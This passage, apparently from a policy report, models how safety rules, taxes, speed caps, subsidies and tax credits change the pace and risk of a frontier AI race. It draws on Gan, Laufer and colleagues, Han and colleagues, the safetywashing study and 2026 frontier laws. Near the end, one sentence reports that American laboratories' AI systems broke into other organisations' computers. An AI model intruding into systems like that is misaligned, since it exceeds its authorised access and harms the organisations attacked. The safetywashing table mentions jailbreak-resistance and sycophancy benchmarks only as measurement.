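| Tests do nothing and cost 1 per unit of speed | 3 | 16.7 | 16.7% | −43.7 |
| Speed cap of 2 per firm | – | 4 | 4% | 7.7 |

Society does better with the expensive tests than with the free ones, because their cost also slows the race. The cost slows the race only if a faster firm has to pay more, for instance because it must test every new model. If each firm instead paid a flat 10 a year for the same tests, total speed would be 33.3 again.

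Firms undo more of a safety rule's benefit when only fear of disaster restrains them than when they are also short of money, chips or staff. Suppose development were free, so that a firm's own loss in a disaster was its only reason to slow down. The firms would race at a total speed of 50, with a 50 percent chance of disaster. If a rule halved the danger at any given speed, they would double their total speed to 100, and the chance of disaster would still be 50 percent.

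Both firms gain when the law requires the expensive tests, even though neither would adopt them alone. At the old speeds, testing voluntarily would cost a firm 12.5 and reduce its own expected loss by only 6.25. Its rival would gain another 6.25 and outsiders would gain 12.5. When the law makes both firms test, each gets 38.0 instead of the 32.5 it gets from racing.

Capping each firm's speed at 2 directly brings total speed to the efficient level of 4. The regulator doesn't need to know how much each firm values the prize, as it would to set a corrective charge, because a firm at the cap can't speed up to win it. But a firm has a stronger incentive to break the cap than to skip the expensive tests. If it secretly ignored the cap while its rival obeyed, it would go at about 9.6 and gain about 21, compared with less than 6 from secretly skipping the tests. To enforce the cap, the regulator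 must make the penalty, multiplied by the chance of catching the firm, larger than 21.

### How much safety work achieves in Gan's model

For the scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, Gan calculates the effect of requiring every laboratory to devote more of its computing power to safety.

| Required safety share | Research share when laboratories race | Chance of catastrophe when they race | Chance of catastrophe under a common rule on research |
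|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Five times as much safety work lowers the risk by about 21 percentage points, whereas a common limit on research lowers it by 69 points with no additional safety work.

Safety work has diminishing returns in this model. Half of what laboratories learn about safety needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent therefore makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast. Even so, Gan's formulas imply that the risk would fall to about 46 percent if the laboratories kept their research share at 50 percent. They instead raise it to 75 percent, which loses about a quarter of the improvement.

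Firms speed up because waiting now achieves less. Another month of delay gives safety research time to reduce the remaining danger, but that reduction is smaller when faster learning has already removed much of the danger.

Gan finds a similar loss when safety research becomes more productive at the same cost. If it yields 25 percent more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at an unchanged pace, but the laboratories raise their research share to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. In the cases Gan examines, with safety research up to twice as productive, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk. Less productive safety research also speeds up the race. At three quarters of the original productivity, delay prevents so little harm that the laboratories raise their research share to the maximum of 95 percent, and the risk rises to 89 percent.

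Laboratories may respond less strongly to the 25 percent requirement than they do in the model. A laboratory that puts 25 percent of its computing power into safety and 75 percent into research has none left for customers. It loses nothing by this in the model, which leaves out revenue from customers, but a real company has to pay for its chips. If laboratories kept some computing power for paying customers and so expanded research less, the requirement would lower the risk by more.

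Better safety research can help firms slow down, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, firms give up less speed when the safety threshold rises faster. With the yearly profit rates used earlier and a constant hazard of 0.4 percent a year above the threshold, firms can sustain pacing if the threshold rises at three quarters of racing speed, but not if it rises at half. Even when they can sustain pacing, racing is still an equilibrium. Gan's laboratories can't sustain pacing, because none of them can reward a rival's restraint.

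### When a weak rule lowers safety

Faster racing can cancel the whole benefit of a safety rule, as it does when development is free, but none of the rules described so far leaves the risk higher than before. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe a case in which a rule makes the product less safe. Their model has no race. A general-purpose developer trains a model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. They act in this order:

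1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The developer and the specialist bargain over how to split the revenue.
3. The developer decides how safe to make the general model.
4. The specialist decides how much safety to add.
5. They sell the finished product and split the revenue as agreed.

Either of them can withdraw, in which case both get nothing. In the simplest version, safety is the product's only quality, and customers pay more for a safer product. If β₀ is the safety of the general model, β₁ the safety of the finished product and δ the developer's share of the revenue, the payoffs are

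- δβ₁ − β₀² for the developer, and
- (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)² for the specialist.

Suppose they split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 of safety, so the product reaches 0.50 and each earns 0.1875.

Now suppose the law requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, when it already reaches 0.50. If the developer did no safety work, the specialist would have to add 0.49 itself, whereas without the law it would add only 0.25. The developer can therefore stop all its own safety work and collect half the revenue, which gives it 0.245. The specialist is left with about 0.005, barely enough to keep it in business, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

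A lower minimum can reduce safety more. With the same equal split, a minimum of 0.38 brings safety down to 0.38. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because the developer then earns more by doing its own share of the safety work. A minimum above 0.50 raises safety, although the specialist pays for most of it.

In the worked example by Laufer and colleagues, the two companies split the revenue to maximise their total profit. With the minimum of 0.49, the developer takes 88 percent of the revenue and does half the safety work, and the specialist makes no profit. Safety is again 0.49. The researchers prove that some weak minimum on the specialist alone backfires whenever the two companies share the revenue and their costs have this quadratic form. The range of harmful minimums is wider when the developer gets a larger share.

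A rule that binds both companies can make the product safer and both of them richer. If the general model must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product 1, each company adds 0.5 and earns 0.25, compared with 0.1875 without the rule. A promise to do this would not have been reliable, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would have done best by adding only 0.25. The law prevents the specialist from doing so, just as it made both racing firms in the two-firm example pay for tests that neither would have bought alone. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, slightly raising both companies' requirements always benefits both.

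They also simulated nearly 50,000 games in which companies invest in performance as well as safety. The harmful rules again set a minimum just below the level reached without regulation and fell mainly on the specialist. When rules helped both companies, they placed roughly equal demands on each.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no such backfiring in a model with one developer and several competing specialists. In this model, a minimum on either the developer or the specialists leaves total safety investment unchanged or raises it. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using a simple cost formula and not modelling competition and bargaining directly.

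The two models seem to differ because of their cost formulas. In Tsoy's model, a specialist makes up for any safety work the developer leaves undone, until further work is no longer worth its cost, whether or not a law requires it. A weak minimum therefore gives the developer no new opportunity to leave work to the specialist. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated specialist adds the same amount however little the developer has done, so only the law makes it fill the gap. Which model fits better depends on whether specialists can replace a developer's safety work at a reasonable price. They may be able to for bad advice or offensive language, the kinds of accident Tsoy has in mind.

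Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and neither model covers an accident during training, which would happen before any specialist was involved. The backfiring result is therefore a reason not to regulate only the uses of AI. It is not evidence that a safety rule for the laboratories would lower safety.

Tsoy finds that strict rules reduce profits and may drive the developer out of the market. That exit would deprive customers of a useful product, but in a race it would also remove a competitor, which could lower the risk.

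### When a safety rule suppresses useful innovation

A regulator can also require safety where developers and their customers would be better off without it. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) tries to identify these cases with a model much like the game people played in the online experiment.

As in that game, unsafe development is faster but can lead to a setback in which a developer loses everything it has earned. An unsafe developer moves s steps for every step a safe one takes and has a probability p of a setback. A safe developer needs W rounds to finish, and the first of the pair to finish wins a large prize B. An inspector may also catch an unsafe developer in any round, and the developer then earns nothing for that round.

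In this evolutionary model, developers tend to copy others who earn more rather than calculate their best choice. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start out safe and then copy their rival's last move.

In a short race, almost all the money comes from the prize. Two safe developers each earn B/2W per round on average. Two unsafe ones each earn (1 − p)sB/2W, because they finish sooner but may lose everything. Safety is therefore better for the pair if p is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one wins the whole prize, so unsafe behaviour may still spread. Safe behaviour is more likely to spread than unsafe behaviour only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

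If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, these formulas give three ranges.

| Chance of a setback | Better for developers as a group | What spreads without a rule | Effect of a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Slows useful innovation |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Helps |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Makes little difference |

If the chance of a setback is 20 percent, developers earn 1.2 times as much when all of them are unsafe as when all of them are safe, so a safety rule would cost them a sixth of their income. If the chance is 60 percent, they earn 0.6 times as much when all are unsafe, so the rule would help them. Han and colleagues find that the range in which a rule helps grows with the number of competitors.

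In a long race, developers may have the opposite problem and be more careful than is good for them, because the prize is so far off that revenue in each round matters most. Suppose each pair shares revenue of 4 per round, precautions cost each safe developer 1, and an inspector catches unsafe behaviour half the time. The strategy of always being safe then spreads when it competes with always being unsafe, whatever the chance of a setback. Yet two unsafe developers would earn more than two safe ones if the chance of a setback were below a third. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should encourage risk-taking here, for example by inspecting less.

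These conclusions measure welfare only by the developers' average payoff. They leave out harm to outsiders, so the optimum in the model is what is best for the firms jointly, not the efficient level of precaution for society. In the short race with a 20 percent chance of a setback, safe behaviour would be better for society if each setback did outsiders harm worth more than a third of the prize. If the danger reaches far beyond the industry, the range of conditions in which a rule suppresses useful innovation could be very small.

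In the model, inspection has almost no effect on a short race, because an unsafe developer that gets caught loses only one round's revenue and can still win the prize. Han and colleagues get the same result even if the developer also loses its revenue in every later round. A penalty has to be large compared with the prize, or take the prize away, to change what developers do.

### Tests on paper and standards that age

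Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, and Gan simply imposes the safety shares. In practice, it is much easier for an inspector to count a company's tests and safety staff than to judge whether they make its systems less dangerous. A laboratory could also relabel capability research as safety research, just as it might to avoid a tax.

Companies might therefore do only what satisfies the inspector. In the two-firm example, useless tests that cost 1 per unit of speed still reduce total speed to 16.7, because they work like a tax on speed. Society is better off than in an unregulated race, but a tax of 1 per unit of speed would slow the firms just as much without the wasted work.

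Useless tests are more dangerous when people believe they work. Suppose the tests cost nothing and have no effect, but both firms think they halve the danger. The firms raise their speed to 33.3, and the chance of disaster rises from 25 to 33.3 percent. A bad safety standard can therefore be worse than none. Outside evaluators who are free to design their own tests would make this mistake less likely, provided they don't depend on the company for future work.

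Standards also go out of date. Legislators can require tests only for dangers they know about when they write the law, and a new model may bring others. The law could instead state the goal and let companies or a technical body choose the tests. The rule then keeps up with the technology, but a company that chooses its own tests can choose easy ones. A regulator could approve the tests, though it would need staff who understand the latest systems as well as the companies do.

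Speed caps go out of date too, because the right limit on research depends on how fast computing power grows. A cap that is strict enough one year could be too loose two years later. Inspectors would also find it hard to tell research apart from other work, as they would with a tax on research.

If a rule applies only when a company releases a model, the company can build and use far more capable systems internally without breaking the rule.

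### What the frontier laws require in late 2026

The main laws on frontier AI in Europe and the United States mostly require safety work and disclosure. None sets a general limit on how fast a developer may advance.

The European Union's AI Act has the strictest requirements. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to be in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold the European Commission can change as the technology develops. Companies that use AI in high-risk products have separate duties, which start later. Because developers have duties too, the Act does not leave safety to these specialists alone, which is the arrangement that backfires in the model of Laufer and colleagues.

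The Act also lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers could delay a particular product. Under a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, developers promise to continue with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. That could stop a dangerous project, but each developer sets its own criteria, and one that finds its risks acceptable can proceed as fast as it likes.

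California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers decide what their frameworks contain, which makes the law less likely to go out of date but also lets a company that sets low standards comply by meeting them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

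Both state laws could still help with a later speed limit, because they give outsiders a written commitment to check and some information about what has gone wrong. But their penalties are too small to restrain a race by themselves. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, and New York at most $3 million for a repeat violation. For a company with billions of dollars in revenue, a few days' lead over a rival could be worth more than either fine.

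## Subsidies for safety research that also advances capabilities

Like a tax, a safety subsidy lets developers choose their own speed. But it can speed up the race, either by making careful development cheaper or by funding research that makes AI systems more capable.

### How much of the cost to pay

Suppose again that testing in the two-firm example halves the danger of each unit of speed and adds 1 to the unit's cost. Testing reduces a firm's own expected loss by only 0.5 per unit of speed, so the firm won't test unless somebody else pays at least half the cost of testing.

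| Share of the cost the government pays | Do the firms test? | Total speed | Chance of disaster | Society's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% or 25% | No | 25 | 25% | −60.6 |
| 50% | Yes | 25 | 12.5% | −35.6 |
| 75% | Yes | 28.6 | 14.3% | −47.2 |
| 100% | Yes | 33.3 | 16.7% | −63.2 |

A subsidy of 25 percent changes nothing. At 50 percent the firms are just willing to test, and they keep their old speed because one more unit of speed still costs them 2. A larger subsidy makes speed cheaper, so they go faster. If the government pays the full cost of testing, society does slightly worse than with no tests, because it has to pay for the tests in a faster race.

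Each firm bears a quarter of the harm its speed adds. A 75 percent subsidy would therefore lead it to choose exactly the tests that are worth their cost to society. But the firm would also go faster than with a 50 percent subsidy, so no single rate corrects both its choice of tests and its speed.

### Paying for inputs or for results

A government can pay for inputs, such as researchers' salaries and computing time. It then doesn't have to measure how dangerous a system is, but it pays even if the work achieves nothing. It can instead pay for results, which requires a reliable way to tell whether a system has become safer.

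Payments for results can restrain the race directly if going slower counts as a result. Paying each firm 10.5 for every unit of speed it gives up below 12.5 would have the same effect on its choices as the efficient charge, and total speed would fall to 4. But this would cost the government about 110 per firm, more than the prize is worth, and new companies might enter the race just to be paid for slowing down.

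Subsidies for inputs may replace money a developer would have spent anyway. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). The paper uses the same starting allocation as Gan's model, in which safety gets 5 percent of computing power. At that allocation, a 25 percent subsidy for all safety computing would give a laboratory that kept its safety spending unchanged the equivalent of 1.25 percent of its computing budget, which it could spend on capability research. Subsidizing only spending above a past level would avoid most of this waste.

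The source of the extra computing power for safety also matters. If a laboratory takes it from capability research, the frontier slows down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* concludes that it is better to take the computing power from customers than from research if customers would still have a large enough share after the takeoff. Otherwise, research should contribute too. A subsidy that buys additional chips takes nothing from research, so it doesn't slow the frontier. Early subsidies do more good in this model because safety knowledge reduces every later hazard.

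### When spillover cancels the benefit

Capability spillover is the extent to which safety research also makes systems more capable or cheaper to develop. To see its effect in the two-firm example, let c be the development cost of a unit of speed and h the danger it adds, which were 1 and 0.01 originally. A disaster costs each firm 100, so the firms add speed until 50/X = c + 100h, where X is total speed. The chance of disaster is hX. Substituting 50/(c + 100h) for X and dividing the top and bottom by h gives

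chance of disaster = 50/(c/h + 100)

The chance therefore depends only on the ratio of cost to danger. The table leaves out the cost of the research itself.

| What the research achieves | c | h | Total speed | Chance of disaster | Society's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1% | 25 | 25% | −60.6 |
| Halves the danger | 1 | 0.5% | 33.3 | 16.7% | −29.9 |
| Halves the danger, cuts the cost by a quarter | 0.75 | 0.5% | 40 | 20% | −36.2 |
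| Halves both | 0.5 | 0.5% | 50 | 25% | −46.8 |
| Cuts the danger by a quarter, halves the cost | 0.5 | 0.75% | 40 | 30% | −66.2 |
| Halves the cost | 0.5 | 1% | 33.3 | 33.3% | −79.9 |

Safety research reduces the risk only if it cuts danger by a larger proportion than it cuts the cost of speed. If it halves both, the firms double their speed and the risk stays at 25 percent. Society still gains 13.9, because it gets more progress for the same total spending and the same risk. This would be a good return for a general research programme, but a funder who wanted to prevent a disaster would not have made one less likely.

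A firm has no particular reason to choose research with little spillover. Suppose only one of the two firms can do research, and it can choose a project that halves its development cost or one that halves the danger of its speed. Either project saves the firm 0.5 per unit of speed, so it gains 8.9 either way. But the chance of disaster falls to 20.2 percent if the project halves the danger and rises to 28.6 percent if it halves the cost. A subsidy that treats the two projects alike leaves the firm indifferent between them, and the firm will choose the more dangerous one if it saves even slightly more.

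### Evidence on spillover

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop this method to make AI do what people want, but it also made language models much more useful. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same method. It is hard to say how much this sped up the race, since companies that wanted to sell chatbots had reason to develop something similar anyway.

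In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether more capable models automatically score better on safety tests. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score that combined its results on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Then they compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. A correlation of 100 percent would mean identical rankings. For comparison, the ordinary capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5 percent on average.

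| What the benchmark measures (higher scores mean safer) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Resisting prompts people wrote to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

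About half of the safety benchmarks in the study closely tracked capability. The choice of metric can determine whether a benchmark does so. On the same test questions, two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations with capability of 95.5 and 20.1 percent.

A high correlation between safety scores and capabilities means that a developer can raise its safety score by building a more capable model, which is a serious problem for a government that pays for results. The correlation does not show that safety research makes models more capable, so these figures are only indirect evidence of spillover. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommend repeating such checks as training methods change.

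Later work gives other reasons for caution. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that giving people finer control over an AI system can also help those who want to use it for harm. Research on such techniques may therefore reduce danger less than it seems to. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that AI tools could speed up both capability and safety research, but that safety research may be harder to accelerate because safety is harder to measure. A subsidy for general research tools could then do more to make fast development easier than to reduce the danger.

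### A safety fund that leaks

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) studies leakage in the pre-emption model, where developers deploy at an expected loss if the prize falls within the "suicide region". An intermediary helps laboratories share data and computing power, charges a fee for each deal and spends the money on safety research. The leakage is the fraction ρ of that money that advances capabilities instead. The rest helps developers learn to make their systems safe, which eventually closes the suicide region.

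If safety research starts from nothing, Kapelko's upper limit on the waiting time is proportional to 1/√(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the money that goes to capabilities. Losing half the money raises this limit by 41 percent, and losing three quarters doubles it. The lost money also makes the prize grow faster, so a developer may deploy before the region closes. When ρ is large enough, each additional deal does more harm than good, and expanding the fund doesn't help.

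The region disappears only if the loser gets part of the prize. Suppose the loser gets 10 percent, deployment costs 10 and a catastrophe costs each developer 100, as in the earlier example. Systems would then have to be 98.75 percent likely to be safe before the region disappeared. Kapelko also bases ρ on the kind of correlation between benchmarks and capability that Ren and colleagues measured, which is different from the share of research money that leaks into capabilities.

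### Helping one developer

A government could subsidize only one developer, perhaps the most capable or the most cautious. Jensen and colleagues examined this in their model of compute prices by giving one developer cheaper compute than its rival.

A very large subsidy makes disaster very unlikely. When the favoured developer's compute is almost free, its rival can no longer compete, so the developer can put its resources into safety. This assumes that the developer cares about performance only as a way to win. If better performance brings in money even without a rival, the developer will keep improving it.

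A small subsidy may instead increase the danger. In the earlier example where θ is 2, so that safety falls steeply as performance rises, a developer starts with 9 to 1 odds of avoiding disaster. If the subsidy leads it to double both uses of compute, its odds fall to 6.4 to 1. Quadrupling its safety compute and leaving performance unchanged would have raised the odds to 18 to 1, but the developer has little reason to do that while a rival is close behind.

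Jensen and colleagues then looked at a race in which one developer gets twice as much performance from the same compute, and a subsidy halves the price for whoever receives it. The best choice depends on how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe:

- If it is much harder, giving no subsidy is best, although helping the more productive developer does less damage than helping the other one.
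- If it is moderately harder, helping only the more productive developer is best, because a larger lead lets it spend more on safety.
- If it is hardly harder at all, helping the less productive developer is better than helping the more productive one. A wider gap would push the weaker developer to cut corners.

The last result applies when every developer can cause a disaster. If only the winner can cause one, helping the more productive developer is better in nearly all cases, except where safety improves strongly with performance.

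The effect of subsidizing the more cautious developer depends on why it is cautious. It may believe that safety takes a lot of work. In that case, if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster and the other developer thinks safety is trivially easy, the subsidy should go to the cautious developer. When the two developers' beliefs are closer, the same subsidy can reduce safety.

A developer may instead be cautious because it has more to lose in a disaster. In many of these cases it is better to subsidise its less cautious rival. The rival is quick to sacrifice safety when it falls behind, so giving it an advantage makes it less likely to do so, while the cautious developer keeps most of its safety work anyway. This is a pattern in computed examples and not a proof, and Jensen and colleagues found the cases that depend on fear of disaster especially hard to summarise.

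### Rewarding safe developers or punishing unsafe ones

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) compares rewards with punishments in the evolutionary model from the previous section. The model has no government, although Jensen and colleagues described these incentives as subsidies and taxes. A safe developer can speed up another safe one, for example by sharing staff or knowledge, or slow down an unsafe one by refusing to work with it or reporting it. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

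In the earlier short race, two safe developers move as fast as unsafe ones if each gives up 0.5 of its own speed to add 1 to the other's. These rewards lower the threshold above which safe behaviour spreads from a 78 percent to a 67 percent chance of a setback. Punishment lowers it by the same amount if a safe developer gives up 0.75 of its speed to slow an unsafe one by 0.75. Raising both numbers to 1.5 lowers the threshold to 33 percent, but then neither developer can finish the race.

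Rewards help only if they speed up the recipient more than they slow the giver, whereas punishment works even when it slows both sides equally. Developers also do better by accepting rewards without giving any, so few keep giving them. A government or charitable fund would not face that problem.

Punishment, however, can also suppress unsafe development when the risk is so low that developers as a group earn more by taking it. Rewards did not have this effect in the simulations. Han and colleagues therefore suggest rewards when the risk is unknown and penalties when it is clearly high.

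This advice depends on what makes development dangerous. In the model, a safe developer causes no danger however fast it goes, so extra speed is a harmless reward. In the two-firm example, speed itself is dangerous, so the same reward would increase the risk.

### Subsidies, audits and fines in a supply chain

Tsoy compares subsidies with audits and fines in the model where competing specialists adapt one developer's AI. All three can increase safety investment. Audits and fines cost the government little but reduce the companies' profits, which might slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies increase both safety and profits but require funding.

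The effect of a subsidy also depends on which company receives it. As long as the specialists add to the developer's safety work, a modest subsidy to the developer only replaces work the specialists would have done, and total safety stays the same. A subsidy to the specialists increases total safety. If accidents are inversely proportional to the amount of safety data, paying half the cost of the specialists' data raises the total amount of data by 41 percent and reduces accidents by 29 percent. Fines that double the specialists' losses from accidents would have the same effect on safety. But if the developer already does so much safety work that the specialists add nothing, a modest subsidy only has an effect if it goes to the developer.

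Tsoy's developer may also do less safety work than would be most profitable for the industry. The specialists would gain by paying the developer to do more, but they don't because each negotiates its own fee. The government could subsidise the developer and recover part of the money by taxing the companies that benefit.

In Tsoy's model, safety work never speeds up a race, so the comparison is most useful for deciding whom to subsidize for preventing ordinary accidents.

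### Tax credits for safety research

*Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) contains one of the more detailed US proposals for a safety subsidy, a tax credit for safety research. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel say that laboratories invest tens to hundreds of times more in making AI powerful than in making it safe. They also propose incentives for consumers to buy secure AI products and a rule that takes back tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public safety work.

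The case for these subsidies is partly political. American policy treats AI as a race that the country must win, so rules that seem to slow only American companies face strong opposition. A tax credit is easier to pass because it can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, but it also does not change the reward for being first.

The size of the credit also matters. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a 25 percent credit in its *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025). That is too small to get the firms in the two-firm example to test. It would encourage precautions that companies already find almost worthwhile, but those may not be the ones that matter most in a race.

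Companies would also have a reason to relabel capability work as safety. ARI deliberately proposes a broad definition of qualifying research, with eight areas that include alignment, transparency, governance and data privacy. Data privacy may deserve support, but it has little to do with catastrophe. Alignment research can include work that mainly makes a chatbot more pleasant to use. A 25 percent credit leaves a company paying the other 75 percent, so it has little reason to claim for useless research but a strong reason to claim for research it wanted to do anyway.

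Ren and colleagues give three reasons capability work comes to look like safety work. People assume that anything by a well-known safety team is about safety, companies want to appear responsible, and researchers want grants. A tax credit would add to the financial motive. Researchers' warnings about how to use a benchmark have not prevented misuse. One bias benchmark includes a set of questions with clear answers only as a comparison, and scores on those questions have a 76.8 percent correlation with capability. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported its results on them as evidence of safety.

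Arbel (2025) suggested in an earlier draft of *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* that the tax authority could require detailed records and use industry benchmarks to separate real safety work from other work relabelled as safety. Benchmarks would help only if officials excluded those whose scores correlate strongly with capability. Even then, Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark measures safety well.

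The draft took inspiration from the Orphan Drug Tax Credit, which supports research on rare diseases, as TaxProf Blog reported. But a drug company must convince a regulator that its drug is safe and effective before selling it. Without a similar check on AI, a research credit would fund safety work whether or not it succeeded. Taking the credit back from unsafe developers would tie it partly to results. However, this threat is weak for a laboratory that spends little on safety, because it has little credit to repay, and a catastrophe could leave nobody to collect from.

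Governments could also favour safe products when they buy AI. Arbel's AI Frontiers article *Catalytic Regulation* (2026) argues for positive incentives and cites Volvo, which built a successful brand on safety while its competitors concentrated on engines and design. But customers may pay too little for protection against an AI catastrophe because most of the victims would not have bought the product, whereas a seat belt protects the person who buys the car.

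### A public developer that puts safety first

A government could also develop AI itself and put safety ahead of speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, such a developer could offer a safer route to the technology and encourage private competitors to be more careful.

A public developer also adds a competitor, though. Suppose one joins the two firms in the numerical example, competes for the same prize and always goes at a speed of 10. Each firm now gains less from going faster, so it slows from 12.5 to about 10.8. If the public developer's work is harmless, the chance of disaster falls from 25 to 21.5 percent. If each unit of its speed is half as dangerous as a private firm's, the chance rises to 26.5 percent. The public developer reduces the risk only if each unit of its speed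 is less than about a third as dangerous as a private firm's.

A public team that insists on complete safety may have no effect if the fastest developer always wins. In Armstrong and colleagues' example where teams know each other's capabilities, the leader has a capability of 1 and cuts its safety to 0.2 because its rival's capability is 0.9. The public team would need a capability above 1.8 to win, and if it fell short, the other two teams would race as before.

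Taking over the private laboratories would remove this competition within the country, but would be much more drastic. Arbel argues in another article for AI Frontiers that nationalising AI would do more harm than good, and would rather give the government narrower powers, including taxation and a right to order a pause.

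## Rivals that the rule does not reach

Some developers may stay outside a law, tax or agreement because they are in another country or refuse to sign. They can respond by slowing down, keeping the same pace or speeding up, and the value of the remedy depends largely on which they do.

### What a rule on one firm achieves

Suppose the law caps one firm in the two-firm example at a speed of 2, but the other firm is abroad and not covered by the cap. The foreign firm slows from 12.5 to 9.6, so total speed is 11.6, compared with 25 with no cap and 4 if the cap covered both firms. The foreign firm slows because it now wins 83 percent of the time, and going faster would raise that chance only a little.

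The table repeats the exercise for the other remedies, assuming that firms can pay any damages they owe.

| Remedy | Chance of disaster if it covers both firms | Chance of disaster if it covers one | Speed of covered firm | Speed of rival | Covered firm's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 12.5 | 12.5 | 50% |
| Speed cap of 2 | 4% | 11.6% | 2 | 9.6 | 17% |
| Charge of 10.5 per unit of speed | 4% | 6.9% | 0.4 | 6.5 | 6% |
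| Strict liability | 10% | 14.3% | 3.4 | 10.9 | 24% |
| Tests that halve the danger and cost 1 per unit | 10% | 17.4% | 9.6 | 12.6 | 43% |
| The same tests, with the government paying half | 12.5% | 18.8% | 12.5 | 12.5 | 50% |

Every remedy still lowers the risk, but those that lower it most also take away most of the covered firm's chance of winning. The charge almost drives the firm out of the race, and only the subsidy leaves its position unchanged.

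One-sided restraint achieves less in Gan's model of three laboratories than the one-sided cap above, which brings 64 percent of the reduction in risk that a common cap would bring. When one of Gan's laboratories adopts the best common rule alone, it brings 27 percent of the reduction that would follow if all three adopted it. The figure is similar, at 30 percent, for a milder rule that cuts a laboratory's research share to 10 percent.

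Most of the 27 percent comes from the restrained laboratory. Gan's formulas imply that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 61 percent even if the other two laboratories ignored the restraint. If they slow down too, the chance falls by only about 4 more percentage points.

### Why a rival may speed up

A rival's response depends on how speed affects the chance of winning. In the two-firm example, a firm's chance equals its share of total speed. Suppose it depended instead on the difference between the two firms' speeds, with each extra unit adding 2 percentage points. Two equal firms would have the same incentives as before, and their total speed would still be 25. But if the law capped one of them at 2, the other would speed up to 23. Total speed would not fall, because going faster would be just as useful against a slow rival as against a fast one.

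In Gan's model, a laboratory becomes more likely to win when a rival slows down. Speed becomes more attractive as its chance rises from a third towards a half, because a month's lead changes the odds most when the chance is near a half. But the laboratory also has more to lose in a catastrophe, which makes it more cautious. When one of three laboratories slows slightly, the others slow too if the prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory is worth without it, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main scenario, the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so the others barely respond to slight restraint, though they do slow down when one laboratory almost stops.

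### The case against binding only domestic firms

Opponents of national rules argue that such rules only hand the lead to a less careful foreign rival. The argument needs four things to be true:

1. The rival does not slow down much when domestic firms do.
2. It is close enough to overtake them before they finish.
3. It is less careful, or would use its victory in a worse way.
4. The government cannot slow it down or bring it under the same rule.

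If all four hold, a national rule gives up the lead and may increase the danger. In one example, each unit of the foreign firm's speed is 50 percent more dangerous than the domestic firm's, but the foreign firm doesn't realise this. Without a rule, the chance of disaster is 31 percent. If the chance of winning depends on the difference in speed, capping the domestic firm's speed raises the chance of disaster to 36.5 percent. If the chance of winning depends on each firm's share of total speed, the cap lowers the chance of disaster to 16 percent, because both firms slow down.

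The rival's fear of disaster gives it its own reason to slow down, and the effect is large. In the original contest, the foreign firm runs at a speed of 9.6 beside a capped competitor because it takes its own losses from a disaster into account. It would run at 16.1 if it saw no danger.

It is unclear whether Chinese developers are less careful than American ones. Frudd (2026) reported in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. But American laboratories' systems broke into other organisations' computers several times in 2026, so an American lead does not guarantee that the leader will be careful.

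### How long a leader can wait

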